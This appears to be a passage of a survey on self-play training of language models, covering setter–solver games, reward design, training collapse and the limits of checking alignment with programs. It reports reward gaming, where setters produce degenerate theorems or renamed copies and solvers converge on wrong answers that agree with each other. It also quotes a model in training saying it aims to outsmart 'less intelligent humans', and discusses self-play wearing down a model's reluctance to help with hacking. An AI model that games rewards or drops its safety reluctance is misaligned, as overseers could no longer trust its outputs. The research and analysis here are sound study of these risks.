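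Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both sides. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that sharing parameters mixes up the two objectives, so the attacker might, for example, learn to refuse to write attacks. It trains two separate models, and its payoffs are not exact opposites because the attacker's and defender's goals only partly conflict. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a single model and opposite payoffs, arguing that this makes training more stable. Liu and colleagues' attacker kept producing attacks, which were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The question remains unsettled because they did not compare it with a separate attacker trained alongside the defender.

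## Games in which the model sets its own tasks

In most of the games so far, the prompts came from people or an existing dataset. In a *setter–solver game*, the model writes them itself. As the setter, it writes a task, and as the solver, it attempts the task several times. The solver's reward depends on its answers, and the setter's reward depends on how the solver did. The setter should look for tasks that the solver can do only some of the time, because the solver learns little from a task that it always or never completes. This differs from a safety game, where the attacker gains whenever the defender fails.

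### Answers checked by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. When the input or output is missing, the setter writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output, so nobody has to supply the answers. A program qualifies only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output when run twice.

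Let $\bar r$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The setter's reward is

$$r_{\text{setter}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward for a task that the solver completes only once, but a setter can't guarantee that one success. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the setter's average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, the average peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. It falls to 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and to 0.07 at 1%.

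The payoff in this game does not depend on reproducing data, so the objective is not imitation. The only example that people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Training stops when, for each task the setter can write, the solver either always succeeds or never does. People's preferences do not affect where training stops either. Suppose two models predict the output of every program correctly, but one would help a user defraud a pensioner and the other would refuse. Both receive the same payoff, so training does not push the first model to become more like the second.

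The method improved Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model pretrained mainly on code, from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which was not among its training tasks. The model's combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Llama 3.1 8B gained much less, rising from 16.0 to 19.2.

The setter's reward explains only a small part of these gains. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, but it reached 45.4 when only the solver was trained. In the forum discussion of *Absolute Zero*, one participant doubted that a large supply of tasks mattered much. Another experiment had repeated one or two problems for up to 2,000 steps and come close to the results of training on thousands of problems.

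### Answers scored by a reward model

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate reward model to score answers, because Python can't score replies to most chatbot requests. In the simplest version, the setter's reward is $-V$, where $V$ is the average score of the solver's answers. Unlike the formula in Absolute Zero, this gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver can't do at all. After 1,000 rounds, one of the setter's prompts asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver answered that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level. The true figure is about 11 times, but the reward includes no check on such facts.

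Some runs degenerated. With one reward model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever they were about. Kuba and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the starting model grade each exchange from 0 to 7, on criteria such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the user would like the response. This grade is added to the rewards of both the setter and the solver, so the setter now earns $-V+V_Q$, where $V_Q$ is the average grade. The separate reward model still supplies the competitive part of the game.

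In the experiments, GPT-4o compared trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the original model on AlpacaEval. Ties were counted separately, so the original would win about a third of the time against itself. The model trained by self-play with the added grade won 40.6% of comparisons, and the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts won 40.9%. When self-play started from the reinforcement-learning model, it raised the win rate to 43.1% with the added grade and lowered it to 40.0% without. The largest gains came on open-ended conversational prompts, and performance fell on some ordinary user queries.

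Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play*, begin with prompts written mostly by people. Their method, eva, chooses prompts by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the solver gets. Nobody knows the best achievable reward, so eva uses the spread among several sampled answers:

$$\text{info}(x)=\max_y r(x,y)-\min_y r(x,y)$$

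The setter is a fixed procedure that favours prompts with a large spread and rewrites them, for instance by adding constraints. The solver then trains on its best and worst answers with DPO or a similar method.

After one round of DPO, Gemma 2 9B had a win rate of 51.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A second round raised this to 60.1% with eva's prompts, or 59.8% with new human prompts. When the prompts to rewrite were chosen at random, rather than by regret as in eva, the win rate was 57.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the length-controlled win rate hardly changed.

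The spread is an imperfect measure of regret. If all the sampled answers are equally bad, the spread is zero even though a much better answer may exist. The spread can also be large because the reward model scores the answers erratically. Ye and colleagues found that eva's gains were larger with better reward models.

| | Absolute Zero | Language Self-Play | eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Model | Model | Rewritten human prompts |
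| Setter favours | Tasks solved some of the time | Low scores on clear, well-answered tasks | A wide spread of scores |
| Answers scored by | Python | Reward model and frozen copy of the model | Reward model |
| Human preferences enter through | Nothing in the payoff | Reward model and grading instructions | Reward model and original prompts |

The last two methods have preference objectives, with the weaknesses of any learned judge.

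### Safety concerns about Absolute Zero

During training with Absolute Zero, a Llama 3.1 8B model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". *Absolute Zero* calls this an "uh-oh moment" and mentions several such cases. It acknowledges that it did not address how to manage self-improving systems safely, and concludes that the method "still necessitates oversight".

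The model wrote this while setting a task. Its instructions were to write a puzzle that would challenge a test subject, and its reward rose when the solver failed, so wanting to outsmart the reader was close to what the role required. The remark is therefore weak evidence of any wider aim. But the reward depends only on the task and the solver's success rate, so training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to a high-reward puzzle, including reasoning people would find alarming.

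A participant in the forum discussion of *Absolute Zero* described a more specific danger. A solver might fail a task, such as one involving hacking, because it finds the task objectionable. The setter would receive the same reward as for a task that is hard in the usual way. The solver would then learn to overcome its reluctance, and the change might spread to unrelated behaviour, as it did in the insecure-code experiments described earlier.

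*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder became less safe after training with Absolute Zero, but an examination of the self-generated problems and solutions suggested that bad data was probably not the cause. Supervised fine-tuning reduced safety more, to a safe rate of 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. Earlier research also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. *SEABench* (2026) argues that comparing models before and after training does not show that self-generated training caused the failures.

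### Why training collapses

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two safeguards that Absolute Zero combines. The first is a *gate*, which admits a task to the training data only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. The second is a *grounded* reward, which depends on the program's true output. Without grounding, the solver's reward for an answer is the share of its 16 answers that agree with it, and the setter measures the solver's success against an output the setter made up.

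Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no post-training, to predict the output of Python programs. They repeated the experiment in a toy language where every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language.

| Gate | Setter's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
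| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, training collapsed only without the gate. The data then filled with programs whose output can change from run to run, for example because Python does not always list the items of a set in the same order. This makes a grounded reward uninformative. A solver rewarded for agreement instead fails by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero.

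With the gate on, the agreement reward raised accuracy to 67% even though the solver never received the correct outputs, which is another example of sharpening.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than grounding the reward. Their Python results support this, but grounding also mattered in the toy language. Without the gate, models there with a grounded solver stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got worse. The toy language doesn't allow ambiguous tasks, which are some of the tasks the gate is meant to remove. The experiments used only one small model.

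They also describe a *Grounded Proposer Paradox* ("proposer" is their word for the setter). With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the setter's reward was grounded. They attribute this to a grounded setter writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily, whether right or wrong. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox concerns the speed of the collapse. In the toy language, the run with the grounded setter ended higher, at 38% against 18%. With the gate on, models trained with the same combination of rewards learned normally.

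When the gate admitted 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the solver's reward began to diverge from its accuracy on the training tasks, though test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy fell from 65.1% when the gate admitted 20% of these tasks to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even at 40%, the average score on a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

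Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving once the solver had exhausted the older tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals entered the data.

### A third role

A task can pass screening and still be useless for training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), when they trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved theorem, the setter wrote a simpler related one. When the setter's reward depended only on difficulty, it eventually produced long statements made of parts joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the originals. The solver could prove many of them, but this did little to help it prove the original theorems.

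Self-Guided Self-Play adds a *guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores whether each new theorem is relevant and cleanly stated. The setter's reward is the product

$$R_{\text{setter}}=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

so a theorem of the right difficulty earns nothing if the guide gives it zero. $R_{\text{solve}}$ resembles the reward in Absolute Zero, but it also excludes the easiest 30% of each batch.

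After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version could solve in four attempts each. The smaller model had far more attempts, about 1,900 per theorem counting its work on invented theorems. The fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off, and the estimate for self-play was 7% higher.

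The guide accounts for a small part of that lead. The estimated limit was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Setters that had no guide and did not see the unsolved theorems gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Aiming at particular theorems therefore seems to matter more than scoring the results.

The guide also depends on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems generated during a long test run, identified flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. They expect that the guide will have to learn during training for the method to solve the hardest problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards a task if training on it would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In the theorem-proving experiments, this reward encouraged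 the setter to submit renamed copies of the theorem it started from.

### Which parts of alignment a program can check

According to a survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), self-play research is concentrated in areas with checkable answers. Some aspects of alignment can also be checked. A setter could ask the solver to delete duplicate files from every folder except one called "Taxes", and a program could compare the folders before and after. The setter could also ask the solver to run some tests and report the results, and a program could compare the report with the log. Such tasks could teach a model to respect stated limits and report its work accurately. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) already trains models on self-set tasks that span several applications, checking the result against a reference state.

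But suppose the user forgets to mention the tax folder. The right action then depends on what the user would have wanted, and no program can look that up. A program also can't look up whether a letter of condolence is kind, or whose interests should count for more when they conflict.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) gives open-ended tasks a checkable result by turning them into a game in which the players have different information and fixed rules decide the winner. The rules make the result certain, but the method still assumes that winning requires a good answer.

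The model could also supply the missing judgment itself. In the forum discussion of *Absolute Zero*, one participant compared the method to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because both turn what a model has already learned into a reward. The same loop could therefore train a model on its own predictions of what people prefer. The participant added that nobody knows what kind of moral reflection this would require, or where human feedback would still be needed.

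*SIGMA* (2026) comes close to this proposal. People supply a written specification of how the model should behave and a short list of topics and threats. The model then writes pairs of similar tasks that differ in one key fact and call for different behaviour, and a rubric for scoring responses. It checks that a good sample response passes the rubric, that bad ones fail, and that the rubric agrees with the specification. These checks can catch careless tasks, but the same model performs all of them. If it misinterprets "harm" in the specification, the task, the rubric and the verdict can all contain the same mistake.

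Rewarding the setter for difficulty could make this worse. In mathematics, a success rate of 26% often means that the model is still learning a skill. On a question such as whether to tell a dying relative a painful truth, the model may give conflicting answers because people disagree. A setter with Absolute Zero's reward would favour such questions, even though a rubric is least reliable on them.
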